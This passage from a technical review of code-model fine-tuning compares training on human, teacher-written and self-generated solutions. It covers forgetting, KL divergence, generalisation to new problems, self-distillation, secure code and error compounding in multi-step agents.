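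### Masking the improbable tokens

If improbable tokens cause the forgetting, removing them from human solutions should protect the model too. Wu and colleagues tested this with a method called selective token masking. Before training, the model reads each human solution and computes the perplexity of every token, which is one divided by the token's probability. Training then leaves out all tokens with a perplexity above a threshold $\tau$:

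$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t\,:\;1/p_0(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\, \le\, \tau} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before training. With $\tau = 2.5$, only tokens with a probability of at least 40% count. In the list problem from the introduction, a student that nearly always writes loops would get no training on the programmer's `&`.

This method removed about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens and prevented nearly all the forgetting. Llama's average on the other tasks fell by 0.2%, and Gemma's rose by 0.4%. The method took under five minutes of computing time for Llama, while sampling and checking Llama's own answers took 17 hours.

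For Llama, the choice of which tokens to mask was essential. Masking a random quarter of them left a loss of 40.4%, and masking the most probable quarter left 33.0%. For Gemma, even random masking cut the loss from 38.2% to 8.6%, which the theory does not predict. But a few very improbable tokens caused most of Gemma's loss. Masking only those with a probability below 0.1%, about 6% of the total, reduced the loss to 2.9%.

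Masking also limits what a model can learn, because it removes the parts of the human solutions that the model would not write itself. After masked training, Llama solved only about seven more of the 378 MBPP test tasks than before, and Gemma solved no more. Masked training barely changed the weights of either model, which limits how much they can forget. Llama's weights moved by 0.55, compared with 17.75 after training on unmasked human solutions and 6.53 after training on its own answers.

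Small weight changes do not guarantee less forgetting, however. Wu and colleagues limited the changes with weight decay and dropout, two standard methods against overfitting, while training on unmasked human solutions. In one run, Llama's weights moved by 0.54, almost the same as with masking, but the model still lost 11.2% on the other tasks. Training Gemma on rephrased and human answers moved its weights by nearly equal amounts, 5.78 and 5.69, but the losses were 3.2% and 38.2%.

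### Smaller steps and a KL penalty

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Wu and colleagues used 0.00002 for their main comparison. When they lowered it to 0.0000001, the loss with human solutions shrank from 34.7% to 1.6% for Llama and from 38.2% to 4.7% for Gemma. Llama's MBPP score rose by 1.3% instead of falling. Masked training still did slightly better at the low rate. For Llama, the gap was three percentage points on other tasks and less than one on MBPP.

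Another remedy is to add a penalty to the loss based on how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, measured by KL divergence. When Llama was trained on human solutions with this penalty, its performance on the other tasks fell by just 0.2%, and its MBPP score rose by 2.2%. The reported weight change for this run is zero, so the model can hardly have learned anything, and the MBPP gain is probably noise. Gains of this size are common throughout the experiment, so the experiment is a better test of forgetting than of learning.

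The 34.7% loss came from combining human code with a learning rate that was too high for it, so training on human code doesn't inevitably cause a loss that large. Training on the model's own answers at the same rate led to a much smaller loss, which is a practical advantage when a developer can't try many settings.

### Correct answers from the initial model

*Retaining by Doing* reaches a less favourable result for self-generated data. The experiments trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and none of the training was on code. They compared three methods:

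- SFT on the model's own answers, with five samples per prompt from the initial model and only the correct ones kept.
- SFT on correct answers from a teacher, Llama 3.3 70B.
- Reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers as it trains.

The table gives the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models:

| Model and training task | Own answers | Teacher's answers | Reinforcement learning |
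|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Training on the model's own answers caused less forgetting than training on the teacher's in three cases and more in the other three. Reinforcement learning caused almost no forgetting in any of the six.

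GRPO differs from SFT in several ways, so the researchers tested which one mattered. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers as GRPO does, learned less but in most cases forgot roughly as little. The fresh samples were therefore the most likely reason that GRPO forgot less than SFT.

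In another experiment, the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, and SFT used the correct ones. Two Qwen models trained this way on instruction-following and knowledge tasks scored at least as high on those tasks as with the teacher's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers that a model had written during a reinforcement-learning run also caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT.

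Repeated sampling is several rounds of test filtering in which each round continues from the previous round's model. The multi-round experiments on code mostly measured programming scores, so they do not show whether repeated sampling would also protect a code model's other abilities.

### Forward and reverse KL

The explanation in *Retaining by Doing* depends on the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the divergence from the data to the model, called forward KL, which is large when the model gives low probability to something in the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence from the model to a target, called reverse KL, which is large when the model produces things that are rare under the target. That target is

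$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $p^*$ becomes the filtered distribution $q^*$.

Forward KL is usually thought to preserve old behaviour better, because it spreads probability over everything in the data, while reverse KL can settle on one part of the target. One study examined this with a simple one-dimensional model. The target distribution has two peaks, a large one for old knowledge and a small one for the new task.

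When the model could form only one hump, forward KL caused less forgetting than reverse KL, as is usually expected. By the time the model had learned 90% of the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old hump under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model started with two humps, reverse KL caused less forgetting. Forward KL stretched the small hump towards the new data and took probability from the old one, reducing the overlap by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the small hump across and left the old one almost unchanged, though it began to cause forgetting too when the new task was further away.

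Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked out the mathematics. Suppose that the two humps do not overlap, that the model has already learned the shape of both, and that it gives the old one a weight of $w$. If the training data contain only the new task, the forward KL is

$$\log \frac{1}{1-w}$$

For a target that gives the old hump a weight of $a$, the reverse KL is

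$$w \log \frac{w}{a} + (1-w) \log \frac{1-w}{1-a}$$

With $a = 0.75$, these come to:

| Weight on old behaviour | Forward KL, new data only | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

Forward KL is lowest when the model has dropped the old behaviour completely, and reverse KL is lowest when it keeps the original weight.

This comparison is uneven because the target for reverse KL includes the old behaviour and the data for forward KL do not. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a share $\lambda$ of the SFT data comes from the old task, forward KL is lowest when the model gives the old behaviour weight $\lambda$, so the old behaviour survives. The two-hump example also leaves out prompts. A real model has a separate output distribution for each prompt, so code and mathematics answers do not have to share the same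 probability. It forgets mathematics only if training on code changes parameters that both depend on, and the example does not describe how that happens.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting for any training method. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and reinforcement learning. At equal scores on the new task, SFT on a stronger model's answers or on reference answers caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

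The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, averaged over prompts from the new task. It explained 71% of the variation for the language models. Developers can measure it without any data from the old tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a large model might forget.

The researchers tested the idea more strictly with a small image network, which they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it to recognise digits and clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how well it still recognised clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could get a perfect score in many ways, just as many different programs can pass the same tests.

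One experiment compared four sources of labels for digits. The first labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The second randomly chose 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The third was reinforcement learning, which let the network settle on any correct labels. The fourth was an ideal labelling, which stayed as close as possible to the original network's probabilities while using only correct labels.

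For example, suppose that the network is given a 4 and assigns probability 0.50 to the label 4, 0.10 each to 2 and 8, 0.05 each to 0 and 6, and 0.20 to the odd labels together. By the minimum-distance result for test filtering, the closest correct distribution drops the odd labels and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8. Its KL divergence from the network's distribution is $\log(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats. Always using the label 0 gives a divergence of $-\log 0.05$, or 3.00 nats.

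Training on the ideal labels caused the least forgetting, even less than reinforcement learning. Across all methods, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, which explained 96% of the variation. Changes in the network's weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used. The training algorithm therefore affected forgetting only through the network's final distribution.

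Shenfeld and colleagues also used the science questions to test the effects of fresh sampling and learning from mistakes separately. A model trained only on correct answers sampled from its current version forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO. A model trained on both correct and incorrect answers from fixed outside sources behaved like one trained with SFT. This supports the conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* that fresh samples protect the model from forgetting.

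Later tests of the KL measure on language models have given less clear results. In *Retaining by Doing*, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, which accounts for only about 27% of the variation. When Qwen2.5 1.5B trained on general knowledge, using its own answers led to a smaller KL divergence than using the teacher's (3.0 against 9.2) but slightly more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one data set and often a negative one on another, with only six runs for each combination of model and task. KL divergence distinguishes reinforcement learning from SFT quite well, but it poorly predicts which of two SFT data sets will cause less forgetting.

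### Does careful tuning remove the difference?

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons made SFT look worse than it is. Researchers usually choose the settings that score best on the new task, and these can cause much unnecessary forgetting. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5 7B trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored one point lower on the new task but nine points higher on the old ones.

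They also repeated the case from *Retaining by Doing* in which SFT did the most damage: Llama 3.1 8B lost 38.5 points on other tasks after learning general knowledge from the teacher's answers. With different settings, SFT matched the gain from reinforcement learning and caused essentially no forgetting. This is strong evidence against the view that external data always make a model forget.

Training on the model's own output still had an advantage on one of the three main tasks Joshi and colleagues tested, legal questions from the US bar exam. They compared SFT with a newer kind of self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and learns from the token probabilities of a copy that can see the reference answer. If the model could lose no more than three points on old tasks, SFT gained 7.3 points on the legal questions and self-distillation gained 18.5. The two were about equal on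 science and tool use. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates, as masking did for Wu and colleagues.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings and still found substantial forgetting when models of up to 14B parameters learned the same science task. They did not go below a learning rate of 0.00001 for SFT, so they may have missed settings that cause less forgetting. The disagreement is not fully explained.

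Joshi and colleagues saw most of the losses on tests that require writing, such as code, mathematics or text that follows instructions. Scores on tests with fixed answer options stayed fairly stable. This fits the suspicion about GSM8K that fine-tuning often changes how a model answers more than it changes its knowledge. The losses still matter for code models, because programming is a writing task.

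### Why the two main experiments differ

Wu and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers reduced forgetting, while *Retaining by Doing* found that it often did not. Part of this conflict is only apparent, because the two studies made different comparisons. Self-generated answers can cause much less forgetting than MBPP's human solutions and still cause more than reinforcement learning. The external data also differed. MBPP's solutions are bare code written by human programmers, while the external answers in *Retaining by Doing* came from another chat model and were probably closer in style to the trained model's own.

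The amount of training was also very different. For Llama's self-generated MBPP set, Wu and colleagues chose the most predictable answer to each of 213 tasks. *Retaining by Doing* used 10,000 to 13,000 prompts per task, with up to five answers each. The small models trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the main rate in the MBPP experiment. The two rates are not directly comparable, though, because Wu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

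A fixed set of self-generated answers matches the model closely at first, but less so as training continues. With at most five samples per prompt, the model can overfit to those particular answers, as Kruszewski and colleagues warned, and move well beyond the filtered distribution. Fresh samples prevent this because they change with the model, and once nearly all of them are correct, further training changes the model little. The small image network did not have this problem because it had only ten possible labels and many similar images. This would explain why ideal labels from the original network worked so well there, while correct answers from the original language model did not.

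For code, the evidence favours self-generated answers when training is short and the model can solve the tasks. None of these experiments compared human, teacher-written, fixed self-generated and freshly sampled programs on the same coding tasks with settings tuned for each source.

### Learning from human code without forgetting

A model's own text can also protect it while it learns from external code. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They first had the model generate general text from an empty prompt. During training, they added a penalty for changing its predictions on that text:

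$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{Verilog}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The self-generated text was used only to preserve what the model already knew, and the Verilog examples taught the new skill. Applying the penalty to the self-generated text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Applying it to text from another model's training data worked equally well. But ordinary training on that outside text, without the penalty, caused more forgetting than training on the Verilog examples alone.

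In smaller experiments, Marek and colleagues found that a low learning rate also reduced forgetting but needed many more steps to learn the same amount. With self-generated reminders, they could keep the rate high. The reminders did not work for very small models that had trained on so much text that they had little capacity left, because these models could only learn new things by forgetting old ones.

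## Do the gains carry over to new problems and reworded prompts?

Gains from fine-tuning often carry over to new problems of the same kind, though they are usually smaller. On other kinds of coding work, they can disappear. In the widest comparison, a model trained on self-generated data beat the same model trained on human code on every benchmark, but only one of the leads was large. It is unknown whether the source of the solutions affects how well a model performs on reworded prompts.

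A problem can be new in three ways, and a model can handle one and fail at another. The problem may be of a familiar kind but absent from the training set, like a question from next month's programming contest. It may be a different kind of task, such as editing a file when the training set contained only short functions. Or it may be a familiar problem with altered text, such as a typo in the description or a renamed function in the accompanying code.

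### Self-generated data against human commits

Wei and colleagues tested the two versions of CodeQwen1.5 7B from the SelfCodeAlign experiment on several kinds of work. One had trained on its own examples, the other on OctoPack. In OctoPack's commits, or recorded changes to software projects, the programmer's message serves as the instruction and the changed code as the response. The table gives scores for a single attempt, in percent:

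| Benchmark | Task | Base model | OctoPack | Self-generated | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Short Python functions | 45.7 | 50.6 | 67.1 | 16.5 |
| MBPP+ | Beginner-level Python | 60.2 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 2.0 |
| EvoEval | HumanEval problems altered by GPT-4 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 43.6 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest problems since May 2023 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 23.4 | 0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest problems since September 2023 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 22.4 | 3.1 |
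| ClassEval | Whole Python classes | 23.0 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 6.0 |
| ClassEval | Single methods of a class | 52.8 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 7.4 |
| DS-1000 | Data science | 32.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 | 0.9 |
| CanItEdit | Edits to existing code | 38.4 | 36.5 | 39.0 | 2.5 |

The lead is 27 out of 164 problems on HumanEval+, about eight tasks on MBPP+, and seven out of 500 problems on EvoEval. Leads this small could be due to chance on any one benchmark, though all three are in the same direction.

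Some benchmarks leave less room for improvement than others. Qwen's own chat version of the model, whose training data are undisclosed, gives an idea of how much fine-tuning can raise each score. It gained 32.0 points over the base model on HumanEval+ but only 7.0 on MBPP+. Training on self-generated data achieved 67% of the chat model's gain on HumanEval+, compared with 15% for training on OctoPack. The figures are 71% and 43% on MBPP+, 63% and 51% on EvoEval, and 46% and 39% on DS-1000. Limited room therefore explains part of the small lead that self-generated data has on MBPP+. But even as a share of the chat model's gain, its lead over OctoPack is smaller on the other three benchmarks than on HumanEval+.

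EvoEval casts the most doubt on the HumanEval+ result because its problems are also derived from HumanEval. One category contains 100 HumanEval problems with only subtle changes. On these, the model trained on self-generated data scored 60% and the one trained on OctoPack scored 59%. The first model did worse than on HumanEval+, and the second did better. Differences in tests or prompts between the two benchmarks could contribute. The self-generated tasks also started from documented Python functions, the form HumanEval problems take. The 16.5-point lead on HumanEval+ is therefore weak evidence of how the two models would compare on slightly different problems.

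On whole classes, two thirds of the self-generated data's lead over OctoPack came from improvement in the model trained on it. On single methods and edits, the lead came mostly from a drop in scores after training on OctoPack. The single-method score fell by 7.6 points with OctoPack and was almost unchanged with the self-generated data. On CanItEdit, the drop with OctoPack accounts for 1.9 points of the 2.5-point lead. This is surprising, since OctoPack consists largely of edits and should have prepared the model for that benchmark. Training on the model's own programs may have preserved skills it already had, much as it can protect abilities outside coding.

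The averages also don't show a few cases where OctoPack did better. It led by two points in EvoEval's "difficult" and "combine" categories and by 4.6 points on tasks that use the plotting library Matplotlib.

Wei and colleagues also measured speed, which pass rates don't measure, on EvalPerf, a set of 118 tasks with heavy computation. Correct programs from the model trained on self-generated data matched or beat the speed of 79.9% of the reference solutions, compared with 74.0% for OctoPack.

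The two training sets differed in their tasks, format and checking as well as in who wrote the code, so the experiment cannot show that the code's source alone caused any of the differences in results.

### New kinds of game

Zhou and colleagues tested a larger shift with the 14B model that wrote complete computer games. They sorted the tasks into families, such as platform games and strategy games, then trained the model on ten families and tested it on four others: horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter games. Training began with 111 reference games. In each of three rounds, they added the model's own games that launched without errors and retrained from the base model.

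The share of new games that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%. By the end, the model did better on all 25 test tasks. Three repetitions with different random seeds averaged 43.7% after the last round. As a control, the researchers replaced the first round's 67 self-generated games with 67 exact copies of reference games, and the rate fell to 5.6%. This rules out repetition as the cause of the gain, but it does not show how training on 67 new games from people or a teacher model would have affected the rate.

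A game may launch without doing what the brief asked. The share of games that did both rose from 5.0% before self-training to 14.4% afterwards, as scored by a judge model that played no part in training. The improvement was real, but much smaller than it appears from the launch rate.

The original model's errors help explain why the gains carried over. On the training families, 815 of its 888 games failed the launch check, and every failure included code that the game engine could not parse. Every kind of game needs valid code for the engine. Gains from learning a method that suits only certain problems might not carry over as well.

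The gains also extended to new problems that the model had not solved before training. In the APPS experiment, training the smaller model on its own passing programs raised its score by 3.4 points on the 96 test problems it had never solved in its initial attempts. However, a second round on APPS lowered PaLM 2's score on HumanEval, and the gains in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* were mostly limited to contest programming.

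### How earlier studies built a shift

Research on task shift in code predates most of this work on self-generated data. The early studies changed the test data but did not compare sources of training solutions.

Hu and colleagues found that their classifiers did worst when the test programs used a different mix of tokens from the training programs, and that pretraining helped a great deal. On one set of Python programs with this shift, three pretrained models stayed above 88% accuracy, while two small networks reached no more than about 54%.

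In *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023) divided JavaScript functions by organisation, project and folder. They gave each model a few examples from either the target group or unrelated groups. With 32 examples from the target folder, the 700-million-parameter model CodeT5 scored 18.3 at describing functions in words, compared with 5.0 with unrelated examples. At writing functions, it scored 16.1 with examples from the target folder and 15.2 with unrelated ones. Codex, a much larger model, benefited more at writing functions, scoring 25.7 with eight examples from the target folder in its prompt and 16.8 with unrelated ones. The researchers suggest that CodeT5 was so poor at writing code that the shift made little difference. The scores are based on comparing the output with a human reference, not running it, so a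 correct program in another style could score badly.

Unfamiliar software libraries caused larger losses. Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Usage of Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained small models from scratch on Java code that left out chosen parts of several libraries. When the models had to complete calls to the missing parts, one measure of similarity to the real code fell by up to 75%. Fine-tuning on one group of libraries after another taught the new calls but made the models forget earlier ones. Keeping a small store of old examples in the training data reduced this loss. Later studies added shifts between programming languages, as in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*

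### Typing errors, synonyms and rewritten sentences

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, tested whether models still solve a problem when its description changes but its meaning stays the same. They altered descriptions in nine ways. Three changed characters, for example by adding typos, and three changed words, for example by substituting synonyms. The other three rewrote sentences by translating them into another language and back or changing their tense.

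They fine-tuned five open code models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on about 30,000 programming instructions and answers. One version of each model saw the original instructions and others saw altered ones. Their main measure was relative degradation, the share of a model's original score that it loses:

$$\text{RD} = \frac{\text{score on original prompts} - \text{score on altered prompts}}{\text{score on original prompts}}$$

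These are the average results on HumanEval, with a mixture of all nine changes:

| | Base models | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on original prompts | 26.1% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Score on altered prompts | 6.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% |
| Relative degradation | 78.2% | 12.8% | 8.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement on altered prompts, even though its training data contained none. Before fine-tuning, for example, StarCoder 3B's score fell from 20.2% to 3.1% when the prompts changed. Afterward, it fell only from 25.3% to 23.6%. A base model continues a text, so an odd description may lead it to continue in an odd way. Fine-tuning teaches it to treat the description as a request, which would explain why the training helped with changes that were not in the data.

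Training on altered prompts raised the score on altered prompts by only half a point, which is less than one problem out of 161, and lowered the score on original prompts by a full point. Relative degradation falls when the original score falls, so a model can look more robust by getting worse at original prompts. Here, relative degradation calculated from the average scores drops from 14.9% to 10.4%, and nearly two thirds of that drop comes from the lower score on original prompts.

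The averages also combine results that differed by model and by type of alteration. Training on altered prompts raised Code Llama 7B's score on altered prompts from 25.4% to 29.3% but lowered DeepSeek-Coder's from 45.2% to 42.4%. Training on character changes reliably reduced relative degradation, while training on rewritten sentences had no clear effect.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) shows the same conflict between measures. It uses the ReCode test, which changes descriptions, function names, and the syntax and layout of code. Among models with 6 billion parameters, the CodeGen models succeeded most often in the worst case. But they did worse when measured relative to their original scores, partly because those scores were higher.

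Liu and colleagues paired every version of the prompts with the same solutions, so their experiment does not show whether it matters who wrote the solutions. No published study appears to have varied both the wording of the prompts and the source of the solutions. Gibbs Fine-Tuning varies the descriptions when the model writes its programs, but not when the model trains on those programs.

### When the teacher can see the answer

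Some of the strongest evidence that self-generated training can fail on new problems comes from mathematics, and from a method that differs from test filtering. It is the kind of self-distillation that Joshi and colleagues used on legal questions, with a copy of the model as the teacher. If the copy sees extra information $c$, such as a correct solution, the loss for the model's own answer $y$ to a problem $x$ is

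$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Only the first distribution changes during a training step. The loss does not depend on whether the answer is correct. In test filtering, by contrast, the model writes programs without help, and test results determine which programs it trains on.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a model reasons more briefly and expresses less doubt when it can see the answer. They gave 100 mathematics problems to a 7B model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Without help, the model averaged 13,054 tokens per response and used about 183 words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". When it could see a full solution, it averaged 1,873 tokens and nine such words.

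A student that learns from this confident copy may stop checking its own work. On the 2024 AIME, which was not in the training data, this training cut the 7B model's score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. The loss was smaller when the copy saw only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning behind it.

Kim and colleagues also ran a version that is much closer to test filtering. They used SFT to train the model on 800 correct responses of its own, written either without help or with the solution in view:

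| Training responses | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Correct, written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Correct, written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Both training sets were self-generated and contained only correct answers. Training on the responses written without help caused little loss, but also little gain. This is evidence that the losses don't come from self-generated data in general.

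It is less clear that the missing expressions of doubt caused the damage. The harmful responses were also much shorter, so they may have left out useful reasoning along with the doubt. To test this, Kim and colleagues penalised ten words that express doubt during GRPO. The scores fell, but less than before, and the responses again became shorter, so length could still explain the damage.

With 128 training problems or fewer, learning from the copy quickly raised the training score and made responses up to eight times shorter. But the fewer problems the model trained on, the more its performance dropped on new ones.

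### New tests are not new problems

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two versions of the method and found similar failures in code. Hübotter and colleagues had earlier reported that one version beat GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6. In their experiment, the teacher saw a successful program from the same batch, along with error messages. But they trained and tested on the same problems, and held back only some of the test cases.

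Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems themselves into two halves. They trained three models on one half, with four random seeds each. After 200 steps, the scores had changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Training problems, new tests: self-distillation | New problems: self-distillation | New problems: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
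| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The large gains on new tests did not carry over to new problems at all. A memorised correct solution will also pass new tests of the same problem, so holding back tests cannot detect memorisation. Qwen3-14B also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each training problem after self-distillation than after GRPO, which is consistent with memorisation. Any experiment that uses test filtering and evaluates a model on its training problems has the same limitation.

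In mathematics, the second version did improve scores, but mainly because the student learned to write out its reasoning, not because the teacher was shown the solution. The student, Qwen3-8B, can write long reasoning first or answer more directly, and it averaged 19.3% on three competitions when it answered directly. Training it to match a teacher that reasoned at length and was given the correct solution raised this to 33.1%. The score was 33.2% when the teacher was given a solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when it was given no solution. If the teacher did not reason at length, the score stayed near 20% in every case.

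These results support part of Kim and colleagues' account, since showing the teacher a solution didn't help the student. But an irrelevant solution held the student back as much as the right one, so how much the teacher knew about the answer can't be the whole explanation. The two studies used different training methods, which may explain some of the conflict.

A short calculation shows why test filtering has a better theoretical basis. Let $Z_\theta(x)$ be the pass rate on a problem, $r$ the test result and $q^*$ the filtered distribution, as before. The direction that raises the pass rate fastest is

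$$\nabla_\theta Z_\theta(x) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = Z_\theta(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q^*}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last expectation is the direction of SFT on the model's filtered programs. For a single problem, the first small training step on test-filtered programs therefore moves the model exactly in the direction of a higher pass rate. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that learning from a teacher moves the model in the same direction if the teacher's distribution is the model's own, but with the probability of every correct answer raised by the same factor. A copy of the model that has been shown a solution does not necessarily have that distribution.

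Cosine similarity measures how well each method's direction agrees with the one that would improve the score on new LiveCodeBench problems. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposing ones. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.12 with GRPO and −0.17 with self-distillation. For Olmo, it was 0.42 with GRPO and 0.06 with self-distillation. The calculation does not guarantee results on new problems, so test filtering can still overfit, as it did in later rounds on APPS.

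### Security

A program can pass every functional test and still let an attacker read private files. Filtering with ordinary tests keeps such programs, whether they come from the model being trained or an external source. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) cites an estimate that about 40% of the code snippets from GitHub Copilot, a widely used programming assistant, contained vulnerabilities. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), 37.4% of the examples that a leading teacher model wrote as secure code still had security problems. Showing the model the findings of security-analysis tools and asking for a correction cut this to 12.7%. Three corrections cut it to 9.4% but made the code needlessly complicated.

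No published experiment appears to compare the security of the same model's code after training on its own solutions and after training on external ones. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) came closest in *SecureVibe*, but they used the two sources one after the other. They first trained a 35B Qwen model on trajectories from stronger models. Some of these trajectories showed how to plan for security risks or write security tests. They then continued training on the model's own attempts, using either GRPO with rewards for passing functional and security tests or self-distillation from a teacher copy that saw hints about the likely vulnerability.

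They tested the model on 78 tasks from SusVibes, a benchmark of features to add to real Python projects. All 78 involved at least one type of vulnerability that was absent from the training data:

| Training | Working solutions | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 |
| Teachers' trajectories | 24 | 10 |
| Teachers' trajectories, then GRPO | 26 | 12 |
| Teachers' trajectories, then hints | 30 | 15 |

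Much of the gain in secure solutions came from having more working ones. With hints, the share of working solutions that were secure rose more modestly, from 38% to 50%. On 140 tasks from another benchmark, BaxBench, GRPO did better than hints, with 25 secure solutions against 19. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model earned the full reward during training. About 30% of its attempts passed both kinds of test on training tasks like those in BaxBench, compared with 15% on tasks like those in SusVibes, so GRPO had less to learn from on the SusVibes-like tasks.

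The success with hints seems to conflict with the failures on mathematics and contest problems. The results may differ because a hint about a vulnerability names a risk to look for, while a full solution reveals the answer. Kim and colleagues also saw less harm when the teacher had less information.

Training a model on secure examples does not always make its code more secure. When Wang and colleagues trained the model only on teachers' trajectories that ended in secure solutions, its share of working solutions on one set of held-out tasks rose from 58.3% to 62.0%, but its share of secure solutions fell from 13.3% to 9.3%. On another set, both shares rose by more than nine percentage points.

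## Does the comparison change for coding agents that act in many steps?

Yes, at least in theory, because a student's departures from its teacher's runs can compound over many steps. In early experiments, though, weak agents improved more when trained on teachers' runs than on their own. Two November 2026 experiments with more capable agents got their best scores when the student acted for itself and a teacher supplied part of the training signal. Neither experiment compared this method with carefully tuned training on successful teacher runs, which has matched it on other tasks.

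### How errors compound

Suppose an agent has learned from a teacher's trajectories. At each step it has a 2% chance of doing something that takes it outside the situations they contain. If the steps are independent, the chance that a 50-step run stays on familiar ground throughout is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so 64% of runs leave it at some point. If the agent never finds its way back, it spends an average of about 19 of its 50 steps in unfamiliar situations. In a run of 100 steps the average is about 57, so doubling the length triples the number of such steps.

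Ross, Gordon and Bagnell gave the classical bound on this problem in 2011, building on earlier work by two of them. A run has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the teacher visits, the student chooses a different action from the teacher with average probability $\epsilon$. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon$$

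The chance that the student has departed from the teacher by any given step is at most $T\epsilon$. If every step after a departure incurs the maximum loss of 1, the expected total loss over $T$ steps is at most $T^2\epsilon$.

Their remedy, called DAgger, lets the student act and asks the teacher what it would have done in each situation the student reaches. It then adds the answers to the training set and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the extra loss is at most about $uT\epsilon'$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon'$ is the error rate in the situations collected this way, and $u$ is the most loss that one mistake can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The extra loss then grows at most in proportion to the length of the run, $T$, provided that mistakes are easy to repair. In the example, an agent with a 20% chance per step of returning to familiar situations would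 spend at most about 9% of its steps in unfamiliar ones, however long the run.

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound describes the worst case, and a code model may handle an error message well even if it wasn't in any training trajectory. Repair tasks also have a single result at the end, so the extra failure rate can't exceed the chance that the model departs from the teacher at least once.

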